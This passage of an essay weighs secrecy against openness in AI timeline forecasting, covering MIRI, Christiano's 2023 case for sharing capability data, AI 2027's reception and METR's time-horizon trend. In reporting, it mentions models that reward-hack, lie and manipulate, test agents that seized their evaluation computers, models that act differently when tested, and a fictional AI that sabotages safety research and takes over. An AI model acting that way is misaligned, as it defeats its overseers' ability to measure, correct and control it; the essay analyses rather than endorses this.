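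The difficulty is that someone with no secret at all can say the same thing as Alice, and it costs them nothing. So can someone who sincerely believes in a bad argument. Hearing the claim should multiply a listener's odds that the speaker has a good secret reason by

P(claim, given a good secret reason) / P(claim, given no good secret reason).

Suppose one forecaster in ten has a good secret reason, and 90% of those who do would say so. If 30% of the others would make the same claim, hearing it raises the chance that the speaker has a good reason from 10% to 25%. If money and status tempt 60% of the others to make it, the chance rises only to about 14%. The incentives Taylor described therefore hurt honest people with real secrets by making their claims less believable.

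A reply to the Alice example said it would be absurd for Alice to refuse to give even an abstract argument. She could use historical or hypothetical cases without revealing technical details. Or she could tell the secret to Carol, whom she and the doubter both trust, and Carol could say how dangerous it was. If Alice would do none of this, the reply said, she should accept some damage to her reputation.

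Abstract arguments help less than this suggests, because a bluffer can use them too. Asking Carol is a better test, since a bluffer would have nothing to show her. But Carol has to understand the technical argument, and people who can may work for a competitor, or share Alice's assumptions and honestly vouch for a mistake. Carol would also have to judge whether the secret supports Alice's date, because a new training method could be dangerous to publish without showing that AGI is near. METR had a somewhat similar role in 2026, when it examined Anthropic's unpublished evidence.

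In *Occupational Infohazards*, a follow-up to her account of MIRI, Taylor suggested another test for secret knowledge. Mathematicians in the 15th and 16th centuries won public contests with secret methods, which proved that the methods worked without revealing them. She complained that people who implied they had secret knowledge about AGI didn't use it to win bets or persuade those who disagreed.

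An AI researcher can't always copy the mathematicians, because demonstrating an impressive new system shows rivals that it can be built. Bets reveal less, since a forecaster could build a record by betting on earlier milestones, such as test scores by certain dates, without explaining her method. But it might take years to distinguish her skill from luck, which is too long if she expects AGI in two.

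Taylor's own experience shows how easily a listener can be mistaken about whether there is a secret. She recalled Soares telling her that the pieces needed to build AGI were probably already out there and someone just had to put them together. He wouldn't give her any details because that would be dangerous, and she thought he was implying that he knew which pieces they were.

Soares remembered the conversation differently. He said Taylor had been arguing that AGI wouldn't arrive in their lifetimes, and he had replied in exasperation that, for all they knew, the missing ideas were already in the published literature. He denied claiming to have identified them, and Taylor added corrections to her post. In an earlier reply, Soares had said he thought she was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but that they had regularly misunderstood each other. It seems that when an organisation is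 known for keeping secrets, people can take even an admission of ignorance as a hint that it knows something.

Taylor's broader complaint doesn't depend on who remembered this correctly, or on anyone at MIRI being dishonest. MIRI asked a lot of its staff and donors because it believed its work could be extremely important. It withheld the information they needed to check that belief, saying the information was dangerous, and they couldn't check whether it was dangerous without seeing it.

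### What a strategy can reveal

Another suggestion in 2019 was to keep some technical details secret but discuss strategy openly. The reasoning was that people who want interested readers to have better beliefs about AI strategy should favour public discussion, because it will do more good than harm, and that anyone who wants those beliefs to be worse is probably not acting in the readers' interest. A critic replied that the same argument would sound just as reasonable about almost any subject, so it couldn't outweigh specific evidence that a particular discussion was dangerous.

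It can also be hard to separate strategy from technical facts. If an organisation's strategy heavily emphasises biosecurity, for instance, readers can infer something about how it thinks the risks from biology compare with those from other sciences. The commenter who made this point gave the Soviet copy of the Space Shuttle as an example. If the Americans had been hiding a use for the Shuttle, Soviet officials might have discovered it by asking what the Americans knew, even if they would never have thought of it otherwise.

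Since there was no secret use, the example shows only that a rival may start looking for one. It also fits poorly with the case for secrecy, because the Soviets became suspicious of a decision that had no convincing explanation. A respected forecaster who predicts AGI in three years "for reasons I can't share" may prompt competitors to start a similar search. They have less reason to look for a hidden idea if she can support the date with public trends. If the trends point to a much later date, however, competitors will notice the gap and may try to explain it.

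### How the positions have changed

MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* reported that the institute's main private project, which sought a basis for safer AI outside the usual methods of machine learning, had "largely failed". Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main focus. Soares wasn't sure whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. In 2018 he had expected secrecy to speed up the research significantly, but outsiders can't judge whether it did. Most of MIRI's other research was also private by default, and MIRI warned that the work it did publish was unrepresentative.

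In 2018, when describing MIRI's alignment research, Soares wrote that "we really genuinely don't mean outreach". In 2021, a commenter responding to Soares insisted that MIRI was not an advocacy organisation because it had said almost nothing for four years. But since 2023, MIRI has put policy and communications ahead of research and called for an international halt to progress towards AI smarter than humans.

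A reader commenting on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* welcomed the change, reasoning that if alignment research can't go faster, capabilities research has to go slower. But the reader wondered whether people hired for their technical knowledge would be good at policy and outreach. MIRI has since promoted a book to the general public, an effort that *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* describes as unlike anything MIRI had tried before.

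This doesn't mean that MIRI came to agree with Taylor. MIRI can warn the public about superintelligence without publishing the kind of technical work that the 2018 policy kept private. Its leaders also had less reason to put secret research first once they had lost hope in their main project.

By 2021 Taylor was writing less about whether short timelines were wrong and more about whether anyone could check the case for secrecy. She had also published forecasting work similar to the post she had once been discouraged from writing, and invited readers to judge how dangerous it was. Vanessa Kosoy, whose research MIRI had highlighted, took a position between Taylor's and MIRI's. She thought secrecy might be justified for technical work, but that MIRI should be more open about its management and high-level plans.

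Many forecasters now publish more than the 2019 compromise would have required. *AI 2027* came with a detailed argument, and METR published the measurements behind its trend in task lengths. Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks most timeline updates don't affect what people should do, but she acknowledges in *Enough about AI timelines* that a good estimate can be useful for outreach.

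The arguments that people withhold when they publish a forecast have also changed. In 2019 they were mostly about untested ideas, such as combining X and Y. In 2026 they are more often about measurements from inside AI companies. An outside reviewer can check these measurements more easily, but they may also be more useful to a competitor.

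## Does openness about AI capabilities leave the world better prepared?

In the summer of 2023, Paul Christiano wrote *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* at the request of ARC Evals, the group that later became METR. The group had been testing agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out multi-step tasks. It had just published an account of this work without transcripts or details of how it built the agents. Christiano thought the group should eventually share much more, including its test tasks, results and observations about where the agents did well or badly. He would even have shared agent designs slightly better than the public ones when the results were hard to explain without them.

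He accepted that sharing information about AI capabilities would speed up AI somewhat. People who had underestimated language models might invest more, and researchers who understood the models' limits might improve them faster. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were still five to ten times larger than the harms.

### Why he expected little acceleration

Christiano thought that the people most excited about scaling up AI were already pushing hard enough to run short of chips, money and trained scientists, so persuading a few more people would add little. People who build language models also learn what the models can do by working with them every day, so a written report is most useful to outsiders, who have less influence over the pace of development.

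He also doubted that most innovations depend on any one publication. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people independently discovered chain of thought, the technique of having a model write out its reasoning before it answers. OpenAI had discussed it before training GPT-3.

This example is less reassuring than it looks. By Christiano's own account, chain of thought didn't spread at first because few people had access to GPT-3 and the technique didn't work very well yet. When many people have an idea but nobody knows whether it works, a credible test result could make it spread.

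### Overhang

Christiano's more surprising claim was that faster progress now could slow progress down later, by using up an overhang of easy improvements.

Suppose language models double in strength every year, and better agent design could make them up to eight times as useful. In one world, people improve agent design steadily, doubling its contribution each year until they reach the limit. In the other, nobody works on it until the fourth year, when everyone does at once.

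| End of year | Strength of the models | Usefulness with steady work on agents | Usefulness with late work on agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 64 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 128 | 128 |

Suppose also that governments start to act when usefulness reaches 16, and that AI becomes dangerous at 128, which happens on the same date in both worlds. With steady work, governments have two years to act. With late work, usefulness doubles every three months in the final year, so they have only nine months, and almost nobody sees the danger coming.

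Christiano acknowledged that useful agents would also attract customers and investors. If that brought the danger forward by six months, governments would still have 18 months' warning instead of nine, but safety researchers would have six months less to do their work.

Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by a day through better agents would give back about half a day later, though he was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9. He also thought a day would be worth about twice as much once AI was very powerful, because researchers could then study dangerous behaviour directly and governments would be paying attention. If *c* is the number of days given back for each day lost, and *v* is the value of a later day compared with a day now, the net effect of losing one day is

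*c* × *v* − 1.

He guessed that half a day would come back for each day lost and that later days would be worth twice as much. The net effect is then 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, which is why he was ambivalent about speeding up agents even before counting any other benefit. If later days were worth four times as much and his other guess held, the world would gain the equivalent of a day. If they were worth twice as much but only a tenth of a day came back, it would lose the equivalent of 0.8 days.

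By the same reasoning, he thought the risk would now be lower if humanity had spent $250 million training GPT-4 in 2012, using a larger number of worse computers. Further progress would then have needed enormous spending, so it would have been slower and easier to regulate.

### What visible capabilities are good for

Most of Christiano's case was about the benefits. A developer that underestimates its own models will probably spend too little on protecting them from theft. Even a careful developer can fail if, for example, it wrongly assumes that a model can't tell a test from real use. Governments respond mainly to dangerous capabilities, so unless there is a disaster, somebody has to measure those capabilities for them. Clear evidence also makes reckless policies harder to defend.

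Christiano thought that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by "tens of percent". His argument depends mostly on this guess, and he said the effect was hard to quantify.

McAleese's guesses, a 50% risk that falls by one percentage point with each year of safety research, allow a rough estimate of what Christiano's argument implies. Cutting that risk by a tenth would remove five points, enough to offset AI arriving five years sooner. No single publication could achieve all of this, but a report that supplied a thousandth of the improvement would remove 0.005 points, enough to offset about 1.8 days. If the same report also led to a lasting 1% rise in computing power, AI would arrive about 2.3 days sooner, so the report would do slightly more harm than good. Christiano's argument therefore supports a general practice of openness much more strongly than it supports publishing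 any particular report.

### From measurements to forecasts

Christiano was mainly defending measurements of existing systems. But he also thought it worth understanding how capabilities are likely to change, so some of his argument applies to timeline forecasts too. A legislature can make the same mistakes by underestimating next year's models as by underestimating this year's. Outsiders also learn more than developers do from a forecast based on public trends.

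The benefits of publishing forecasts are less certain than those of publishing test results, because a forecast is harder to check. Another laboratory can repeat a test of a model within weeks, but a forecast for 2030 may take years to prove wrong. In the meantime, politicians who don't want to act can cite an expert who predicts a later date.

Christiano's argument that agents are unusually safe doesn't apply to forecasts. He was relatively relaxed about attracting money to agents because he thought they were a good way to build powerful AI, but an investor who reads that AGI will arrive in 2028 can put money into any part of the industry.

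The overhang argument mostly fails as well. Christiano pointed out in a footnote that if something speeds up every part of AI by a day, AI arrives a day sooner and *c* is zero. Speeding up a neglected area, such as agents in 2023, slows later progress, but he thought that more and better computing hardware speeds it up, with *c* well below zero. Spending that only buys up existing chips is a milder case, because the next increase has to wait for new factories.

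A forecaster should therefore probably assume that a lost day won't be regained later. If Christiano had halved his estimate of the harm because of overhang, removing that discount would reduce his ratio of benefit to harm from 5–10 to 2.5–5. That would still favour publication, but with less room for error, and the original ratio was already a wild guess.

### The case for keeping ideas private

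An alignment researcher took almost the opposite position in a 2024 LessWrong post, arguing that nearly all ideas about AI are potentially dangerous to spread and that trusted safety researchers should discuss them only in private.

One argument against openness starts from the claim that building an aligned superintelligence is considerably harder than building just any superintelligence. Many more people are attempting the easier task, with far more money and computing power, so they will probably get more out of a paper that both groups read. Safety researchers need to finish first, so a paper that helps them is still harmful if it helps their competitors more.

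The researcher also rejected the common excuse that an idea is already public, arguing that not everyone pays attention to a public idea, and that people shouldn't spread it even slightly further when it is already widely known. Calling an idea frightening doesn't help much either, because readers still learn that it is powerful. The researcher conceded that secrecy would make alignment harder and that no good system existed for sharing work privately, but still advised people to keep their ideas to themselves.

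This would rule out publishing a forecaster's inside-view reasons. What it implies about publishing dates is less clear. The post encouraged writing that would help capabilities researchers realise what they were doing and stop, and a forecast might do that. But its point about attention applies to any forecast that makes AI seem more exciting.

Several commenters replied that safety researchers rarely know anything the companies don't. It is hard to think of an idea that helps much, and harder to persuade busy researchers to try it. One commenter said people outside the leading labs often overestimate how new their ideas are, because so much of the best work is secret. If they are too afraid to test an idea, they may never find out that it doesn't work.

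Another commenter roughly estimated that if capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers by more than ten to one and are equally good, moving every safety researcher to capabilities work would speed it up by less than 10%. If safety research continued as before while capabilities sped up by the full 10%, its speed relative to capabilities would fall to 1/1.1, or 91%, of what it was. If ending publication slowed safety research by half, its relative speed would fall to 50%.

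The weakness in this calculation is that research doesn't contribute in proportion to the number of people doing it. While working on alignment, Christiano helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Geoffrey Hinton said the method made today's public chatbots possible and gave OpenAI a huge advantage over Google. One reader raised the method as a counterexample to the calculation. The commenter doubted that it was one, but safety researchers did at least have something that companies wanted in this case.

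Another commenter replied that extra time helps only if people use it well. If everyone worried about AI stopped publishing, there would be more time but much less research, and universities would be harder to involve. The same commenter thought visible advances in AI had been one of the main things making policy progress possible. Someone else worried that secrecy had already left safety researchers poorly informed, since the first popular agents in 2023 surprised many of them.

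These replies are convincing about ordinary research, and even more so about forecasts by outsiders, who usually have less technical knowledge than the researchers the post was addressing. They are less convincing about measurements from inside a leading company, which rivals don't have and can't easily work out.

### Short-run and long-run effects

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) helps explain why reasonable people disagree so much about this. He thought more openness would mostly be good in the short run, because it lets more people use and improve new technology. He found the long-run effects harder to judge. Openness about code, science and possibly capabilities could help rivals catch up, intensifying the competition just as AI becomes dangerous and leaving the leader less time for safety measures.

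Bostrom thought openness about safety methods and about a developer's goals was plausibly good in both periods. He also noted that the answer depends on whose welfare counts, because people alive today may benefit from getting advanced AI sooner, while future generations have more reason to want it developed safely.

Christiano thought information about capabilities would help most over the next few years, when much of the danger came from surprise. He expected dangerous capabilities to become increasingly obvious later anyway, and he thought a day lost then would do more harm than a day lost earlier. By his reasoning, the case for openness should weaken as AI approaches superhuman ability.

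### The 2023 premises in late 2026

Christiano's prediction about investment is the hardest to test. Chips did become scarce, as Epoch AI's figures show, but computing power for training has still been growing about fivefold a year. In November 2026 Christiano said the current pace couldn't continue indefinitely, but that there was "really no evidence" of a slowdown within four years (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). His claim that early investment slows later progress could still be true, because nobody knows how fast AI would be advancing now if investors had held back in 2023. But if superhuman AI arrives in 2027 or 2028, a slowdown in 2031 will come too late to help.

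His optimism about agents has held up less well. In 2023 he expected agents to work through steps that people could understand and would approve of, and he thought they might become as useful as humans before showing any serious reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). According to the summary of his recent lectures in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. In one incident, agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation.

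Christiano did distinguish between agents assembled from understandable parts and systems that developers train as a whole to get good results, and he considered only the first kind unusually safe. Developers have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for its results. Information that helped people build agents in 2023 may have helped create demand for the second, more dangerous kind.

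His example of a careful developer's mistake has turned out to be realistic. He said in one of the lectures that AI systems can now recognise when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator (reported in Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). That makes it more important for developers and governments to know what models can do, but it also makes published test results less trustworthy.

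The automation of AI research affects both *c* and *v*. According to a forecaster whom thezvi quotes, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Suppose early work on agents saves developers a task that would once have taken half a day. At double speed the task would take a quarter of a day, so *c* falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Christiano expected this in 2023, but he thought the value of a later day would rise to match, since AI systems would get more done in it. If *v* doubles to 4, the net effect is still zero, but that requires AI to speed up safety research as much as capabilities research. If *v* stays at 2, each day of acceleration loses half a day overall.

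People have also reacted to the growing capabilities, as he predicted. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described calls from inside AI companies for a slowdown. About 1,337 employees then asked the US government to help pace AI progress, according to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter. Pacing is milder than pausing. One supporter, quoted by thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compared pausing to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car.

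Published measurements probably didn't cause much of this. Employees of AI companies can see what the newest models do without reading a report. For outsiders, achievements may matter more than test scores. Christiano said many people found the sudden run of AI results in mathematics in October 2026 an "extremely alarming warning shot", BetaKit reported. A call to slow down also may not lead to a policy. In a post on X quoted by Axios, New York legislator Alex Bores wrote that technology companies have long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory audits.

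### What Christiano says now

In 2023 Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that extremely powerful AI had about a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. When he returned to Patel's podcast in November 2026, he gave roughly a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down (quoted in thezvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). He said the most obvious mistake in his predictions was that "things have moved way faster than I anticipated".

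He set out the danger in three public lectures in Toronto that month. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control what happens on Earth and people could not stop them. He thought the chance would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He stressed that any such number was a subjective opinion.

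According to Christiano and Wiblin's summary, Christiano thinks the world should probably slow down now, until it has the security, governance and risk management it would need to stop later, when stopping matters most. Thezvi describes this more strongly, as a call to pause progress on the algorithms behind the most advanced AI. One of Christiano's reasons is that if a company builds a dangerous model and delays its release, the model could be stolen, which would make a pause much harder to maintain.

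This may be consistent with his 2023 view that time later is worth more than time now, because the later period he had in mind may already have begun. He also now doubts that developers could slow down in the middle of an intelligence explosion without preparing first, so a day of delay in late 2026 could be valuable both for the research done that day and for making further delay possible. A publication that speeds up AI by a day now therefore does more harm than one that did so in 2023.

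Christiano doesn't seem to have said publicly whether he still thinks the benefits of sharing are five to ten times the downsides, but he still favours some form of openness. When he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, he said the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", according to Raj in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. He also recommended transparency, among other measures, in Toronto.

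His own forecast changed partly because of published evidence. On the podcast he said his main recent updates included the findings about Anthropic in METR's report, along with AI's performance in mathematics and computer science research. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027 after the same report. Thezvi objected that much of both changes should have come months earlier, because the report only confirmed what the trends and the companies' own staff already indicated. Even so, if people who follow AI for a living needed the report, most legislators probably did too.

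## Does telling the public that time is short improve understanding and policy?

Few people outside the field will read a technical report on how fast an AI company is improving its models. A good story can reach far more of them, and *AI 2027* was an attempt to write one. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues at the nonprofit AI Futures Project published it in April 2025 and have changed their forecast dates several times since. Their experience gives some idea of what the public learns from a short timeline and what happens when its forecasters revise it.

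### The story and its date

The scenario begins in mid-2025, when AI agents are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable at work. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, focuses on AI that can speed up AI research, and by early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI. A year later, its AI can do almost all of the company's coding, and China steals the model. AI systems then improve themselves until, by about the end of 2027, they are far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, somebody leaks a memo about it to the New York Times, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

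AI 2027 has two endings. In the one its authors thought more likely, the race continues, AI gradually takes control of the economy, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the fictional company OpenBrain slows down for a few months and builds aligned AI, though a small group of people may hold most of the power.

Lifland explained why the team wrote a story in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview. He said that people often claimed AI might take over, but hardly anyone had worked through what that would look like. He thought a concrete scenario would feel more real than an abstract argument and would give critics something definite to disagree with. The team added the hopeful ending partly because a single ending might have made them look more confident than they were. They also tried to write a story in which the world slowed down long enough to solve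 alignment comfortably, but couldn't think of realistic politics for it.

The story was based on fairly serious work. Kokotajlo and colleagues ran about 25 tabletop exercises, took comments from more than 100 people, and threw out a complete draft and started again. Scott Alexander then rewrote their text to make it more engaging.

Adding detail to a forecast makes it easier to read but less likely to come true. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AI develops in the story. But a writer who always chooses the most likely next event will describe a future that is too uneventful. In Lifland's example, something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month. It is never the most likely event that month, but the chance that it happens at some point in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or 52%.

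The date in the title caused more trouble. Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028 by February 2025. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander asked whether the team expected things to move this fast and answered "Sort of no". He suggested treating the story as an 80th percentile fast scenario, meaning there was about a one in five chance of events moving at least that fast. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. But Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the story was the team's "best guess at each moment" of what would come next.

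Both descriptions can be accurate. A forecaster might give AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spread the other 50% thinly over the following decades. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is the end of 2029, so a story in which AGI arrives in 2027 is faster than most of the futures she expects. Newspaper readers would find this hard to work out from a title.

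### Who read it, and what they took from it

Rodriguez and Cox, who made a podcast episode about the team's later work, say that millions of people read the scenario, including US Vice President JD Vance. Lifland told AXRP that the attention was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected. Yoshua Bengio recommended the scenario, but Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience and a prominent critic of AI hype, dismissed its narrative as "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", quoted in The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*.

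Vance is the reader who matters most for policy. Axios' *First look* also reports that he read the forecast. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian article, says only that he appeared to refer to it in a May 2025 interview about the AI arms race with China.

People on LessWrong disagreed about whether that interview was a success. One thought the scenario had failed completely with Vance, because he still thought a pause might harm America in its race with China. Another replied that American officials had been thinking about competition with China for over a decade, so even a mention by the vice president of a pause because AI might escape human control was an immensely positive result for a single piece of writing.

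The second view fairly describes how much of his attention the scenario got, but attention alone does not change policy. A story about a Chinese theft and a narrow American lead could also persuade a politician to race harder. By July 2026 Axios was describing the Trump administration as having just come around to the idea of AI safety. AI had changed so much in the fifteen months since the scenario came out in April 2025 that it would be hard to credit the scenario for that shift.

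Lifland was pleased overall with how people had understood *AI 2027*. He thought many had correctly concluded that AGI could come soon, and that those who entered AI safety because of it probably understood the danger better than people who came to the field other ways. But more readers focused on the year 2027 than the team had expected. Six weeks after publication, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), a New York Times interview with Kokotajlo, carried the heading "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination", although Kokotajlo's median was 2028.

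The team had also offered thousands of dollars in prizes for alternative scenarios, but Lifland was disappointed with the entries. Criticism was more productive. Because the team had published more than a date, titotal, who had worried about investors, and a commenter called Peter Johnson were both able to find faults in its forecasting model. The team changed the model, dropped one of its arguments for faster progress, and admitted that a graph it had shared didn't represent the model's typical results.

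A survey experiment could separate the effect of a forecast date from the effect of explaining the danger. Researchers would randomly give people one of four short texts, in which AGI arrives in either 2028 or 2050, with or without an explanation of how humans might lose control of it. They would then ask how worried people were and which policies they supported. If the early date alone increased support for investing in AI, and only the explanation increased support for regulating it, publishing a date without an explanation would look risky. Comparing people who read *AI 2027* with people who didn't can't separate these effects, because anyone who finishes 50 pages about AI was probably already interested in it. Even a good experiment would mostly measure what people say just after reading, and those views may not last until an election.

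### Later, then earlier again

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model, which gave later dates than its earlier forecasts. Kokotajlo wrote that things were going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland set out how his and Kokotajlo's median forecasts for AGI had changed over several years. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

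| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | about 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Lifland's forecast had already moved by nearly 30 years before *AI 2027* came out, so a shift of three or four years afterwards was small by comparison. It still made headlines. The Guardian reported that a leading expert had delayed the "possible destruction of humanity", and Antena 3 ran a Romanian headline saying that the end is coming later and AI will no longer destroy the world soon.

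The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had made the same errors. Some implied that the project had been confident about 2027. Several compared the old most likely year with a result from the new model that was closer to a median, which made the delay look bigger than it was. They also attributed numbers to Kokotajlo that the project's website had labelled as Lifland's. The project accepted that it hadn't displayed its old medians very prominently. It has since put Kokotajlo's numbers on the website's front page, because journalists would assume the numbers there were his anyway.

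Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved forecasts for the "automated coder" earlier. The term means AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had kept up a fast trend on METR's tests. Coding agents had also become popular with paying customers, and one of them, Claude Code, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

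Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, made a smaller change in August and added a simpler way of estimating the date. Kokotajlo guessed that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it, and that the gain was doubling every five months. He thought AI could replace the programmers when it made them 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. The time needed is

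5 × log₂(19/1) = 21 months,

which gives May 2028. His overall median, which drew on the full model and other evidence, was November 2027. He gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive by January 2027 and a 90% chance that it would arrive by April 2030. For Lifland the same range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Two people who had worked together for years, using the same data, differed by four decades on the late end of the range. A headline with one year in it can't convey that.

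In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast for the superhuman AI researcher to 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speedup by November had been under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

The press took this revision seriously but questioned it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted the most alarmed forecasters at length. It also reported that they belong to a small community, that many of their premises remain contested, and that OpenAI had found only a small increase in the rate at which its own models were improving. Readers of that article would understand the disagreement better than readers of most of the January headlines.

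### Did changing the date cost them credibility?

Before any of the revisions, one critic on LessWrong concluded from the title *AI 2027* that the team was sacrificing its credibility in 2027 for some attention in 2025. Kokotajlo replied that he would probably have accepted a different title if the critic had objected in time. The team had held a survey to choose one, and in hindsight he thought only *What Superintelligence Looks Like* would have been better. Another participant thought the title hardly mattered, because if AI was obviously transforming the world by the end of 2027, nobody would hold the date against the team, and if it wasn't, calling the scenario *AI 2029* wouldn't have helped.

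How much a missed date should cost a forecaster depends on how sure people thought the forecaster was. Early in 2026 Kokotajlo gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Suppose a reader thinks he is as likely to be right about AI as a sceptic who gives it 2%. If 2027 ends without AGI, the odds in Kokotajlo's favour change by a factor of

0.80/0.98 = 0.82,

and the reader's confidence in him falls from 50% to 45%. That is hardly a disgrace. But if the reader had understood him to be 90% sure, the factor would be 0.10/0.98, and confidence would fall from 50% to 9%. Most of the damage would therefore come from the misunderstanding.

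The November forecast risks a larger loss of confidence. If the chance of AGI before 2028 is put at 50%, the middle of the team's range, a miss would lower the same reader's confidence from 50% to 34%, even if everyone reported the forecast perfectly. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If governments heed the warning and do so, 2027 will end without AGI, and people may ridicule the team even though its warning worked.

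So far the revisions don't seem to have cost them their audience. Mother Jones still counted Kokotajlo among the most influential voices in AI safety eleven months after the "delay". Changing direction may even have helped. If a forecaster's dates always moved later, people could predict the next revision and would be right to discount the current date, whereas the team's dates have moved both ways as evidence came in. (Thezvi's complaint that they should have seen the latest change coming is a milder version of the same criticism.)

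Events have also stayed fairly close to the scenario, which helps. In April 2026 the team judged that the world was moving about 65% as fast as the scenario, and in August about 70–90% as fast. By November they thought AI's contribution to research speed was five months ahead of the scenario.

Most groups of forecasters have underestimated recent AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it less, and only the heads of AI companies mostly overestimated it, by a little. Like the researchers, Todd had underestimated progress in his own widely criticised article about AGI by 2030.

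Ramez Naam, by contrast, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI show much weaker performance than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict, because real work is messier than a test. Between June and October 2026, the length of the real tasks that AI could do reliably at OpenAI grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* implied. Todd and Naam could both be right if AI has beaten expectations on tasks that are easy to grade and fallen short on the rest, but then it is unclear which kind of task matters more for the arrival of AGI.

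### METR's graph

The METR trend that Naam criticises has no plot and no villains, and people misread it anyway. In March 2025 METR wanted to put six years of AI models on one scale, from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could write complex programs. No existing test suited both. METR therefore combined 66 tiny steps of software work, 97 longer software tasks and seven research problems that were each meant to take an expert eight hours. It measured difficulty by how long the tasks take skilled people, and fitted a curve to each model's results. In its simplest form the curve is

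chance of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)*ᵇ*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR calls *h* the model's time horizon.

Clark reported in *Import AI 405* that *h* was about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and that the model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. Those figures fit *b* = 1, which implies that it would complete only 20% of four-hour tasks and would reach 99% only on tasks of about 36 seconds. The last number is an extrapolation that METR wouldn't endorse, since measuring such high reliability would take roughly 300 varied tasks at each length. But it shows that a model that "can do one-hour tasks" may be reliable only on much shorter ones, which matters to anyone who needs the work to be right.

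The forecast was the part of METR's study that spread. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, it will grow from one hour to a working month (about 167 hours, or 7.4 doublings) in a little over four years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* described readers taking this as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years. The essay argued that the study provides little evidence about AGI and, if anything, counts against the most aggressive forecasts. The study covered software and reasoning, where the models are strongest, and its tasks were tidy. On METR's 16-point messiness scale, they averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score at least 9.

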